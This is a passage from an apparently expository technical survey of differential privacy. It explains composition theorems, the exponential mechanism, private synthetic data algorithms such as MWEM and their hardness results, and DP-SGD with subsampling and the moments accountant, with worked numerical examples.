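Together, the k steps are (ε′, δ′)-differentially private. If each step has its own δ, they are (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private.

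For k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.00001, ln(1/δ′) is 11.5. The square root is about 480, so the first term is 4.8. The second term is 100 × 0.01005, or about 1. The total ε′ is about 5.8, compared with 100 for basic composition. With Steinke's sharper average, it is 5.3.

The theorem also reduces the noise needed for a fixed budget. For 10,000 counts with a total ε of 1 and δ of 0.00001, basic composition requires Laplace noise of scale 10,000 on each count, while advanced composition requires a scale of about 500.

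Advanced composition can give a larger total than simple addition. With ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.00001, it does so until about the 24th step. When the ε of each step is above 0.69, it always does so, because e^ε − 1 is then greater than 1 and the second term alone is larger than kε.

The √k reflects a real limit on accuracy rather than a loose proof. Steinke presents a lower bound, due to Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, on the error of any (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism that answers k counting queries. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a mechanism that answers 600,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 people must have a typical error of at least 28 people on some dataset. Known mechanisms add far more noise than that, but their error also grows with √k. The proof of the lower bound shows that accurate answers would be correlated with the rows of the people in the data, and membership inference attacks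 exploit this correlation.

### Steps that depend on earlier outputs

So far the mechanisms have been independent, but in training each step depends on earlier ones. The gradient at step 2, for example, depends on the weights that step 1 produced. An analyst who chooses the next query after seeing one noisy table creates the same kind of dependence.

Dwork and colleagues model this adaptive composition as a game between an adversary and a data owner. In each round the adversary picks a mechanism and two adjacent databases, one with Bob's data and one with junk in its place. The owner runs the mechanism on one of them and returns the output, using Bob's real data either in every round or in none. The adversary tries to work out which, and can base each choice on all the earlier outputs. The databases can also change from round to round, so the game covers Bob's appearances in hospital, employer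 and census data over his lifetime, even if these organizations never coordinate.

The advanced composition theorem still holds when each mechanism depends on earlier outputs. Given those outputs, the next mechanism is ε-differentially private, so its loss lies between −ε and ε and its average loss has the same small upper bound. Azuma's inequality requires only these limits on each step given everything that came before, so the steps need not be independent. In private training, each step must therefore satisfy the definition for every set of weights that the previous steps could have produced.

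The theorem assumes that the ε of each step is fixed in advance. Steinke reports that later work largely extends the results to analysts who also choose each ε as they go.

### The optimal theorem

The 2010 formula is an upper bound on total privacy loss, and nobody knew how loose it was until Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath derived the exact bound in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013).

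Kairouz and colleagues identified a worst-case mechanism, a variant of Warner's randomized response. Its input is one secret bit, such as whether Bob is in the data. With probability δ it reveals the bit outright. Otherwise it reports the bit correctly with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it the rest of the time. They proved that post-processing this output can reproduce the output of any (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism on any two adjacent datasets. Since post-processing cannot increase privacy loss, k such mechanisms reveal no more than k copies of the worst one.

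With δ = 0 and ε = 0.01, the total loss of the copies is 0.01 × (true reports − false reports). Of 10,000 reports, about 5,025 are true on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A total loss of 4.4 requires 5,220 true reports, almost four standard deviations above the average. The binomial distribution gives the probability of every total, and the formula for the exact δ uses these probabilities.

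These are the totals when each step has ε = 0.01 and the overall δ is 0.00001:

| Steps | Basic | Advanced (2010) | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 18 |

The improvement over the 2010 formula is small compared with the gain from basic to advanced composition, but a publisher can use it directly to add less noise.

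### Mechanisms with different ε values

Real releases mix mechanisms with different values of ε. A hospital may use ε = 0.5 for its diabetes count, 0.03 for an average age and 0.01 for each of several tables. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, extended the optimal composition theorem to this case and showed that the exact total is very hard to compute.

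When all the mechanisms have the same ε, the total depends only on how many reports are true, so k mechanisms have k + 1 possible totals. When every ε is different, the total also depends on which reports are true. Forty mechanisms can have 2⁴⁰ totals, or about a trillion, and the formula adds up a term for each.

Murtagh and Vadhan proved that the problem is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P"), so a shortcut is unlikely to exist. The class #P contains problems that involve counting the solutions to a puzzle when any proposed solution can be checked quickly, such as counting the ways to set the variables in a logical formula so that the formula is true. A problem is #P-complete if it is no harder than the class itself and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, since it would also quickly solve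 every problem in the better-known class NP.

The proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal products. Taking logarithms turns equal products into equal sums. If the ε values are scaled logarithms of the numbers, each such split corresponds to a set of true and false reports whose losses cancel exactly. With an exact method for computing the optimal total, one could therefore count the splits. Computing the total remains this hard even if every δ is zero and the ε values add up to a small constant.

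The hardness of computing the exact total matters little in practice, because Murtagh and Vadhan also gave an algorithm that approximates it to any desired accuracy in a reasonable time. They built the algorithm into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish. In their tests with equal ε values, the optimal theorem gave totals 30 to 40% lower than the 2010 formula.

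### Why the theorems are loose for Gaussian noise

"Optimal" here means the best possible total for someone who knows only one (ε, δ) pair for each step. The publisher usually knows much more, for example, that every step adds Gaussian noise.

Suppose a publisher releases 10,000 counts, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 100, and one person can change each count by at most Δ = 1. Steinke shows that the privacy loss of Gaussian noise follows a normal distribution with mean Δ²/2σ² and standard deviation Δ/σ. For each count, the mean is 0.00005 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Sums of independent normal variables are normal, so the total loss has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. A single count with σ = 1 has the same loss distribution, and Balle and Wang's formula gives ε = 4.4 for it at δ = 0.00001.

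If the publisher uses the composition theorems instead, they must first choose an (ε, δ) pair for each step. A small ε does not work, because at ε = 0.01 each step has a δ of about 0.0008, which adds up to more than 8 over 10,000 steps and guarantees nothing. To keep the total δ at 0.00001, the publisher can allow each step 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which uses half the total, and keep the other half for δ′. Each step then has ε = 0.05. The 2010 formula gives a total ε of about 50, and the optimal theorem gives about 34. Dividing δ differently barely helps.

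The true total is 4.4. A theorem that uses only the pair (0.05, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰) gives a higher total because its bound must also hold for the worst mechanism that fits the pair, whose loss is +0.05 or −0.05 at almost every step. Gaussian noise has a typical loss of 0.01 and reaches 0.05 in only a few steps per ten million, so the theorem treats the loss at each step as five times as spread out as it is.

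Kairouz and colleagues also found that applying their general theorem to Gaussian noise requires a larger variance than analysing the sum of the noise directly, by a factor of order ln(1/δ), which is about 11.5 at δ = 0.00001. They concluded that Gaussian noise has no special advantage under composition, because Laplace noise of the same variance meets the same sufficient condition. In an exact calculation, however, Gaussian noise gives a lower total ε. Over 10,000 counts with a noise standard deviation of 141, the total is 2.9 for Gaussian noise and about 4.4 for Laplace noise.

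Private training adds Gaussian noise thousands of times, so overestimating the total privacy loss can make a usable model's privacy guarantee look worthless. The moments accountant of 2016 and Rényi differential privacy of 2017 avoid this by tracking more about each step's privacy loss than a single (ε, δ) pair.

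## 2007 to 2014: the first private synthetic data and its limits

Even with the best accounting, a publisher who adds independent noise to each of k counts needs noise that grows with √k. This matters for synthetic tables because people can use them to answer any counting query. Ullman and Vadhan (2020), in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, credit the first differentially private synthetic tables to Barak and colleagues, who in 2007 published a method that preserves the complete table of counts over all columns. Its error and running time both grow exponentially with the number of columns. Theorists soon found another approach, in which the publisher uses the privacy budget to search for a table that answers the queries well.

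### Choosing privately among options

The search relies on the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar devised for auctions in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. Suppose a thousand people would each pay up to $10 for a song. The seller earns $10,000 at a price of $10 but nothing at $10.01. Adding a little noise to the best price would therefore leave the seller with nothing about half the time.

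The exponential mechanism gives each option r a score s(D, r), which measures how good the option is for the dataset D. Here the options are prices and the score is the revenue. Let Δ be the highest sensitivity of any score. The mechanism picks option r with probability proportional to

exp(ε × s(D, r) / 2Δ).

This is ε-differentially private. Changing one person's record moves every score by at most Δ, so every exponential changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of r is its exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and that sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

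The mechanism usually picks a good option. *Fast-MWEM* (Haris, Choi and Laksanawisit, 2026) gives the standard bound, which is that with K options, the chosen score falls more than 2Δ(ln K + t)/ε short of the best with probability at most e^−t. If the seller considers every whole-cent price up to $10, there are 1,000 options, and one buyer can change the revenue by at most $10. At ε = 1, the seller earns within $198 of the maximum at least about 95% of the time. With a million options, this bound on the shortfall would rise by only $138, because it depends on the logarithm of K.

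### A small table that matches every query

In *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy*, Blum, Ligett and Roth (2013) use the exponential mechanism to choose among entire synthetic tables, an idea they had presented at a conference in 2008. They fix a class of counting queries in advance and express each answer as a fraction of the rows. A table's score is the negative of its largest error on any of these queries. Replacing one person among n changes each fraction by at most 1/n, so the scores have sensitivity at most 1/n.

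The publisher still needs a finite list of candidate tables that is certain to include a good one. Blum and colleagues proved that a small table is enough. If m rows are drawn at random from the real data, with replacement, a standard bound on averages shows that the probability of a given query's answer in the sample being off by more than α is at most 2e^(−2mα²). With Q queries and m = (ln Q)/α², this is at most 2/Q² for each query, so the probability that at least one query is off by more than α is at most 2/Q. This is below 1 when there are more than two queries, so at least one sample of m rows matches the real data to within α on every query.

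Publishing that sample would expose the people in it. The sample serves only to prove that a good table exists among all possible tables with m rows. The publisher lists every such table, including those that contain no real person's data, and uses the exponential mechanism to choose one.

With 60 yes-or-no columns and a billion billion queries, a synthetic table of about m = 16,600 rows is enough to match the real data within five percentage points on every query, however many people the real data cover. There are 2⁶⁰ possible records, so the natural logarithm of the number of candidate tables is about 690,000. If the dataset covers about 28 million people, the exponential mechanism with ε = 1 adds another five points of error, so every answer is within ten points of the truth. Gaussian noise on the same counts, with the same ε and a δ of one in a million, would have a standard deviation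 of about four billion people.

Gaussian noise is more accurate for shorter lists of queries. With a million queries, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 4,200 people, or 0.015% of a population of 28 million. Choosing whole tables is better only when there are far more queries than can be answered accurately by adding noise.

If U is the number of possible records, the error is of order

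(ln Q × ln U / εn)^(1/3).

Squaring the number of queries doubles its logarithm and raises this bound by only 26%. Blum and colleagues also proved a sharper version that replaces ln Q with the VC dimension of the query class, which is the size of the largest set of possible records that the queries can split in every possible way. They showed that the error must depend on the VC dimension to some extent. At ε = 1, the error is at least 13 percentage points if the number of people is at most half the VC dimension.

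Nobody can run this mechanism on a table of useful size, because the exponential mechanism must score every candidate. In the example, the number of candidates has about 300,000 digits. But Blum and colleagues found a fast algorithm for interval queries, such as the share of people with incomes between $30,000 and $50,000. It uses noisy counts and binary search to divide the income scale into stretches that each hold about the same share of people, then places an equal number of synthetic people in each. Most of the error in a query comes from the stretches at the interval's two ends, which it may cover only partly.

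### Correcting a distribution one query at a time

In 2010 Hardt and Rothblum replaced the list of candidates with a single distribution over all possible records. A program starts by giving every record equal weight and corrects the weights whenever it finds a query that the distribution answers badly. Hardt, Ligett and McSherry (2010), in *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release*, combined this update, known as multiplicative weights, with the exponential mechanism. They called the algorithm MWEM. It runs for T rounds, and each round has three steps:

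1. Use the exponential mechanism, with privacy parameter ε/2T, to pick a query that the current distribution answers badly. The score is the size of the error.
2. Measure the real answer to that query with Laplace noise of scale 2T/ε.
3. Multiply the weight of every record that the query counts by exp((measured answer − current answer)/2n), then rescale the weights so that they again add up to n people.

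By basic composition, T rounds with two private steps each satisfy ε-differential privacy.

For example, a survey of 100 people might have two yes-or-no columns, smoking and lung disease. The publisher cares about three counts and runs two rounds with a total ε of 1. The starting distribution has 25 people in each of the four groups.

| Query | Real answer | Starting answer | Chance of selection |
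|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 40 | 50 | 12% |
| People with lung disease | 40 | 50 | 12% |
| Healthy non-smokers | 50 | 25 | 77% |

Suppose the mechanism picks the healthy non-smokers, as is likely. The Laplace noise has scale 4, and if it is −3, the measured answer is 47. The multiplier for this group is exp((47 − 25)/200), or 1.12, and after rescaling, the group has 27.1 people.

This is a timid correction, but the program can repeat it with the same measurement. Repeating it is post-processing and costs no privacy, and Hardt and colleagues did this in all their experiments. The group then approaches 47:

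| Group | Real count | After one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with lung disease | 30 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Healthy smokers | 10 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Non-smokers with lung disease | 10 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Healthy non-smokers | 50 | 27.1 | 47 |

One noisy measurement has improved all three answers. The distribution now has 35.3 smokers and 35.3 people with lung disease, compared with 40 of each in the real data, and the largest error has fallen from 25 people to 5. But the count of smokers with lung disease, which was not on the publisher's list, is less accurate than before. Half the smokers in the synthetic data have lung disease, compared with three quarters in the real data.

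The proof that MWEM works uses relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The distance between the uniform starting distribution and the real data is at most ln U. Each update on a query with an error of α, as a fraction of n, reduces the distance by an amount proportional to α². Since the distance cannot fall below zero, there can be only about (ln U)/α² such updates. This limit doesn't depend on the number of queries, which matters only when the exponential mechanism searches for the worst answer, where the error grows with the logarithm of that number.

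More rounds bring the distribution closer to the data, but they split the budget further and make every measurement noisier. With the best number of rounds T, the error as a fraction of n falls as n^(−1/3) under pure differential privacy, the same rate as for Blum and colleagues' mechanism. If the publisher accepts a small δ, advanced composition improves the rate to n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many people instead of eight. Sampling n people at random from the population already causes an error of order n^(−1/2), so at this rate privacy need not dominate the total error.

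Multiplicative weights are best only when the number of people is small relative to the number of queries and possible records. In *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation*, Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) list three error bounds for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the smallest of which is optimal up to constant factors.

| Best when there are few | Method | Largest error, as a fraction |
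|---|---|---|
| Possible records | Noise on the count of every possible record | √(U ln Q) / εn |
| Queries | Noise on every answer | √(Q ln(1/δ)) / εn |
| People | Multiplicative weights | (√(ln U) × ln Q × ln(1/δ) / εn)^(1/2) |

For pure differential privacy, the optimal rates are still unknown.

These guarantees cover worst-case data and queries, and MWEM does much better on ordinary tables. A few measurements often correct many answers, as in the smoking example. In Hardt and colleagues' tests on real datasets, MWEM answered range queries up to a thousand times more accurately than earlier methods at the same ε. It also improved on earlier results for marginals of standard statistical datasets. Fienberg and colleagues had found that Barak's method needed so much noise on realistic data that its output was not useful.

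MWEM is much faster than scoring every table, but each round takes time proportional to the number of possible records times the number of queries. Fifteen yes-or-no columns allow 32,768 possible records, while sixty allow about 10¹⁸. Hardt and colleagues therefore wrote a version that stores the distribution in separate pieces and joins them only when a measurement links their columns. This version handled real data with 2⁷⁷ possible records.

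Haris and colleagues eliminated most of the time needed to search through the queries. The exponential mechanism is equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise to every scaled score and taking the largest result. A low score can come out largest only if its noise is exceptionally large, so their program uses a fast search index to find the √Q highest scores among the Q queries, then samples the few others that could still come out largest. With a million queries, it examines on the order of a thousand per round. The search index can fail, which adds 1/Q to δ, and the running time still grows exponentially with the number of columns.

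### Why two-column marginals can be hard

Ullman and Vadhan showed, in a result that first appeared in 2010, that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. Under this assumption, no differentially private algorithm that runs in polynomial time (bounded by a fixed power of the number of columns d, such as d³) can turn every table into synthetic data that match all its two-column marginals to within some small constant error.

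The proof uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. Building on a 2009 construction by Dwork and others, the proof starts with a table in which every row is a random message with its valid signature. One counting query computes the fraction of rows with valid signatures, which is 100% for this table. Accurate synthetic data must therefore contain valid signatures. A fast algorithm cannot forge new ones, so it has to copy a real row, which violates differential privacy.

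Checking a signature involves many columns at once, but Ullman and Vadhan needed queries that each involve only two. They used the PCP theorem, a result from complexity theory about proofs that a reader can check from a few bits. Each row now holds a longer encoding of the message and signature, which is valid if it meets many simple conditions, each on a couple of columns. The two-column marginals show what fraction of rows meet each condition. If the synthetic table preserves these fractions, its rows meet most of the conditions on average, so at least one row does. From that row, a decoder can recover a message with a valid signature, which is again either a forgery or a copy.

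The theorem implies that any fast and accurate generator must reveal a whole real row of a table like this, so such a generator can't provide even a much weaker kind of privacy than differential privacy.

A computer can add noise to the marginals almost instantly. A table with 100 yes-or-no columns has 4,950 pairs of columns, and their marginals have 19,800 cells in total. Finding rows that fit all the noisy counts at once is the hard part. Ullman and Vadhan compare this with logic puzzles in which it is easy to state that every clause holds, but infeasible to find an assignment that satisfies even most of the clauses.

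### What "worst case" means

The theorem concerns algorithms that must succeed on every table. The tables on which they fail consist of encoded signatures, whose columns look random but obey many interlocking conditions designed to be hard to satisfy. In a hospital's records, by contrast, age is related to diagnosis and income to insurance, but many other pairs of columns are nearly independent or related only through a third column. An algorithm can exploit this simpler structure even though it would fail on tables of signatures.

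The theorem also describes how running time grows as columns are added, so it does not rule out handling 15 columns by listing every possible record. On a hard table, a differentially private algorithm will be slow or inaccurate, but its privacy guarantee still holds.

According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the algorithms with the strongest theory scale less well than practical ones, which measure selected marginals and fit a model to them. Most work on real tables since 2018 has used the practical approach.

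### Smoother questions

Other theorists have looked for kinds of queries that allow better guarantees. A cell of a marginal has a sharp edge: a person aged 39 is out and a person aged 40 is in. Averages, correlations and many measures of a model's error change gradually instead. Ding, He and Zhu (2026), in *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries*, consider records with d numerical columns, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and queries whose derivatives up to order k are all at most 1 in size. They proved that the best possible error over all these queries at once is of order

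n^(−min(1, k/d)),

up to a logarithmic factor. The rate is minimax, which means that no (ε, δ)-differentially private method can guarantee a better one on every dataset.

For ten columns and a million people, leaving out constants, the rate gives these errors:

| Order of smoothness k | n^(−min(1, k/10)) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.001 |
| 10 or more | 0.000001 |

Once k exceeds d, the error is of order 1/n, the same as for a single noisy count, and extra smoothness does not improve the rate further. The rate for k = 1 was already known. For smoother queries, Wang and colleagues had obtained a slower rate in 2016, and there was no lower bound.

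The method uses simple polynomials, which approximate smooth functions closely. The algorithm computes the averages of a set of polynomials over the real records and adds Gaussian noise. It then finds a distribution with nearly the same averages and draws synthetic records from it. Accurate averages for the polynomials give accurate averages for the smooth functions. With more columns, the approximation needs many more polynomials, and the noise must be large enough to protect all their averages.

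The rates omit constants that can be large. For k = 5 and ten columns, the proof allows a constant of around a million, which far outweighs the 0.001 in the table. The formula is therefore more useful for describing how error falls with more data than for guaranteeing accuracy on a particular dataset. The running time is polynomial in n for fixed k and d, but the exponent is (k + 2) × min(k, d). With k = 2, ten columns and ε close to 1, the running time is n⁸, or 10³² steps for 10,000 people.

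In October 2026, Ding, He and Zhu extended the approach to other families of queries in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching*. One family is the outputs of all small neural networks with bounded weights. For data with ten columns, replacing the real data with synthetic data changes the average output of any of these networks by at most order n^(−0.65), up to logarithmic factors.

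### Queries that form a tree

Ghazi and colleagues asked instead which lists of queries allow a fast algorithm on every dataset. They used a graph with a point for each column and each query, and a line from each query to every column it uses. The treewidth of this graph measures how far it is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. They proved that the running time is polynomial apart from a factor of 2 to the power of the treewidth. Computer scientists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable, because the exponential part of the running time depends on only one parameter.

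Suppose a table has 100 yes-or-no columns, and the publisher wants the marginal of each column with the next. These queries link the columns in a chain, which has treewidth at most 2 however long it is. A program can find the record that scores highest on a weighted sum of the queries by moving along the chain. For each value of the third column, it keeps only the best choice for the first two, then does the same for the fourth column, and so on. This takes a few hundred steps instead of checking all 2¹⁰⁰ possible records.

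One of their algorithms adds noise to the answers and then looks for the synthetic table that best fits the noisy answers. Finding that table is a linear program with a variable for every possible record. The equivalent dual problem has only two variables per query, but a constraint for every possible record. A solver can avoid listing all these constraints if it has a way to find one that a proposed solution violates, and the search along the chain does that. The resulting distribution uses at most 2Q distinct records, however many are possible.

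For small datasets, Ghazi and colleagues run multiplicative weights without writing out the distribution. Their algorithm stores the selected queries and their weights, and draws sample records to estimate answers. Both algorithms achieve the optimal error rates.

The treewidth can stay low even if a single query involves many columns. For example, the US Census Bureau's TopDown algorithm for the 2020 census used nested groups of people, and Ghazi and colleagues recover its speed as a special case. But if the publisher wants the marginal of every pair of columns, the treewidth is d − 1 for d columns, so with 100 columns the factor is 2⁹⁹, which fits Ullman and Vadhan's theorem. A publisher can lower the treewidth by dropping pairs, but the synthetic data may then misrepresent the relationships in those pairs, as the smoking table did.

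## 2013 to 2016: private training of neural networks and the moments accountant

A publisher who cannot measure every pair of columns can instead privately train a generative model to learn the relationships between them, then draw synthetic records from it. This is difficult because training reads the real records thousands of times. Ponomareva and colleagues call private training a workhorse for generating private synthetic data, and its standard form dates from 2016.

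### Noisy gradients before 2016

Even simple models can reveal records. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta point out in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) that the median of a list is usually one of its entries, so a published median income may be somebody's actual income. Programs often store support vector machines, which sort records into two classes, in a form that contains exact training records.

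Williams and McSherry were the first to add noise to the steps of gradient descent. In 2013 Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate studied a version that computes each step from a small batch and uses each record in at most one batch, which keeps the privacy accounting simple. But with 10,000 records in batches of 100, training can take only 100 steps. Any guaranteed bound on the method's extra loss also grows at least as fast as √n for n records.

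Bassily and colleagues dropped the rule against reusing records. At each step their program picks one record at random, computes its gradient, adds Gaussian noise and updates the weights. For n records it takes n² steps, or 100 million steps for 10,000 records. A given record has only a 1/n chance of being picked at each step, which lowers the ε of that step by a factor of about n. By advanced composition, n² steps raise the total ε by a factor of about √(n²) = n, so the two effects cancel and the total privacy loss stays bounded.

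With p weights, the total loss over all the records exceeds the minimum by order √p/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Bassily and colleagues proved that no (ε, δ)-differentially private method can do much better on every dataset. Neural networks do not satisfy either of the assumptions in their analysis, which are that no record's gradient exceeds a known length and that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor valley.

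### DP-SGD line by line

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, enforced the limit on gradients instead of assuming it. Their algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent or DP-SGD, has a privacy proof that holds for any shape of loss. The publisher chooses an average group size L, a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ and a number of steps T. The program starts from random weights and repeats these operations T times:

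1. Include each of the N records in the group independently with probability q = L/N. Abadi and colleagues call the group a lot.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the lot.
3. Measure the length of each gradient. If it exceeds C, scale the gradient down to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
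5. Divide the result by L, multiply it by the step size and subtract it from the weights.

Suppose a network has two weights and C is 1. A record with the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, contributes (0.6, 0.8). A record with the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, contributes its gradient unchanged. Whatever Ana's record contains, adding it to the lot moves the sum by at most 1, so the sum has an L2 sensitivity of C and adding the noise in line 4 is an ordinary Gaussian mechanism.

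Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients for stability, but it can do so after averaging them. That would not protect Ana, because an extreme gradient could still determine the direction of the average. Line 5 divides by the planned lot size L instead of the actual number of records in the lot, which depends on whether Ana's record is included.

The noise can be much larger than the average gradient. With 10,000 records, q = 0.01, σ = 4 and C = 1, a lot has about 100 records, and the noise on each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of 0.04. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, while the average gradient has a length of about 1 at most. Training can still make progress because successive gradients tend to point in similar directions, while the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels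 over thousands of steps.

Line 2 takes a lot of computation. Standard software computes only the average gradient of a batch, so Abadi and colleagues had to write an operation that returns one gradient per record. They also processed each lot in smaller batches to save memory, and added the noise only once per lot.

The training loop works for any network whose loss splits into one term per record, whether the network is a classifier or a generator of synthetic patients.

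### Why the noise goes into the gradients

A simpler method is to train normally and add noise once, to the final weights. The publisher would need to know the sensitivity of the whole training run, which is the furthest that one record can move those weights. For some convex losses, this distance has a useful bound. *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) used this method, and Abadi and colleagues credit it with 83% accuracy on a standard test with handwritten digits.

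In neural network training, one record could change an early step and lead towards a different minimum of the loss, so training with and without that record could produce very different models. According to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), no tight bounds on sensitivity exist for general non-convex training, and computing sensitivity tightly is NP-hard in general. Adding enough noise to the final weights to cover the worst case would make the model useless. Adding noise to the gradients requires a sensitivity bound only for each step, which clipping provides, and composition then bounds the total privacy loss over all steps.

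The guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees the noisy gradient of every step, which is more protection than some publishers need. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that developers of deployed language models don't need to protect against an attacker who holds the weights, because users see only the outputs. Abadi and colleagues were concerned with models stored on phones, where anyone may inspect them, and they also allowed for an attacker who controls all the other training records. A hospital that releases only synthetic rows doesn't need the stronger guarantee either, but having it would let the hospital publish the generator later.

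### What clipping biases

Gaussian noise has an average of zero, so it makes the gradient less precise without biasing it. *Bias-Aware Minimisation* (2023) contains a short proof that the bias in a private gradient comes from clipping alone.

Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, give an example with three records, with values −3, −3 and 9. The model is a single number x, and each record's loss is half its squared distance from x. The best x is the average, 1, where the gradients are 4, 4 and −8 and add up to zero. Clipping them with C = 1 gives 1, 1 and −1, with an average of 1/3, so training lowers x until it settles at −2.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The record at 9 has lost most of its influence. Clipping is meant to limit each record's influence, but as a result a private model can represent common records better than unusual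 ones.

Clipping can also stop training too early. With two records at −3 and 3 and C = 1, the clipped gradients cancel everywhere between −2 and 2, so training may stop at any of these points even though the best x is 0.

These examples do not show that the problem is common. Chen and colleagues proved that clipping keeps the average gradient pointing in a useful direction when the records' gradients are spread symmetrically around their mean. They then projected the gradients from private training on two real datasets onto random planes, and found that the distributions were lopsided at the start of training but soon became close to symmetric. This would explain why DP-SGD often works even when it clips nearly every gradient. When the gradients are lopsided, they suggest also adding some noise before clipping, which reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier.

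A small C distorts the gradients, but a larger one adds more noise, since the noise is proportional to C. Abadi and colleagues recommend setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients during training. That median depends on the real records, and Thakkar and others later proposed estimating such a threshold privately. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) describes a method that rescales the gradients before clipping them. It computes the scales only from earlier private outputs, so the adjustment is post-processing.

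### Privacy from sampling

Line 1 of DP-SGD selects each record independently, which is called Poisson sampling. This affects privacy because a step can reveal nothing about Ana if her record isn't in the lot. Using a random part of the data at each step is called subsampling, and the resulting reduction in privacy loss is called privacy amplification by subsampling.

Take any set S of outputs of one step. Let a be the probability of S when the lot leaves Ana out, and b the probability when it includes her. If the noisy step is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the records in the lot, b is at most e^ε × a + δ. When Ana is not in the dataset, the probability of S is a. When she is, it is

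(1 − q)a + qb ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) × a + qδ.

The sampled step is therefore (ε′, qδ)-differentially private with

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

A similar argument covers the opposite direction, where Ana's record is removed. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, used a single method to derive this formula and related ones, and showed that the formula cannot be improved in general.

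With q = 0.01, sampling reduces the ε of a step from 0.1 to about 0.001, or from 1 to 0.017. For small ε, it divides the privacy loss by roughly 1/q. But sampling cannot replace noise, because a step with ε = 8 drops only to 3.4. On the rare occasions when Ana is in the lot, the output of such a step can reveal her presence almost completely.

Whether the formula holds depends on how the program draws the lot. For lots of a fixed size m drawn without replacement from n records, it holds with q = m/n if adjacency means replacing a record. Drawing with replacement gives a weaker guarantee, because the same record can land in a lot more than once. The formula also requires that the attacker not know who was in each lot, since the proof counts the sampling as part of the mechanism's randomness. Abadi and colleagues assumed Poisson sampling in their analysis, but for speed their code shuffled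 the records and divided them into lots. Later researchers tested this mismatch.

### The moments accountant

A privacy accountant is a procedure that tracks the accumulated privacy loss of a computation with many steps. Instead of one (ε, δ) pair per step, the moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues keeps a list of numbers. For a positive number λ, the log moment of a mechanism is

α(λ) = ln E[exp(λL)],

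where L is the privacy loss random variable and E is the average over the mechanism's random choices. The publisher takes the largest value over all adjacent datasets, in both directions, and over everything the earlier steps could have produced. The exponential gives extra weight to large losses, and a larger λ gives them more. For a single Gaussian release of a count, L is normal with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ, so α(λ) = λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²).

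Log moments add up from step to step, even when a step depends on the outputs of earlier ones. Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses of two steps. The exponential of their sum is a product:

E[exp(λ(L₁ + L₂))] = E[exp(λL₁) × E[exp(λL₂) | first output]].

The inner average is at most exp(α₂(λ)) for every possible first output, because the publisher took the largest value over all of them. This bound is a constant, so it can move outside the outer average, which leaves at most exp(α₂(λ)) × exp(α₁(λ)). Taking logarithms gives α(λ) ≤ α₁(λ) + α₂(λ). For T identical steps, the total log moment is at most T times that of a single step.

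Markov's inequality turns the total back into an (ε, δ) guarantee. It states that a quantity that is never negative exceeds a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. Applied to exp(λL), it gives

Pr[L ≥ ε] = Pr[exp(λL) ≥ exp(λε)] ≤ exp(α(λ) − λε).

The mechanism is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private with δ = exp(α(λ) − λε). This holds for every λ, so the publisher can use the one that gives the smallest value:

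δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

If δ is fixed in advance, the same formula gives ε as the smallest value of (α(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

Markov's inequality makes the bound somewhat loose. For the 10,000 noisy counts whose exact total is ε = 4.4, the log moments add up to λ(λ + 1)/2, and the best λ gives ε = 5.3. This is still far below the 34 given by the optimal composition theorem.

Mironov restated the log moments as a Rényi condition in 2017. Abadi and colleagues had already noted the close connection.

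### The mixture that must be bounded

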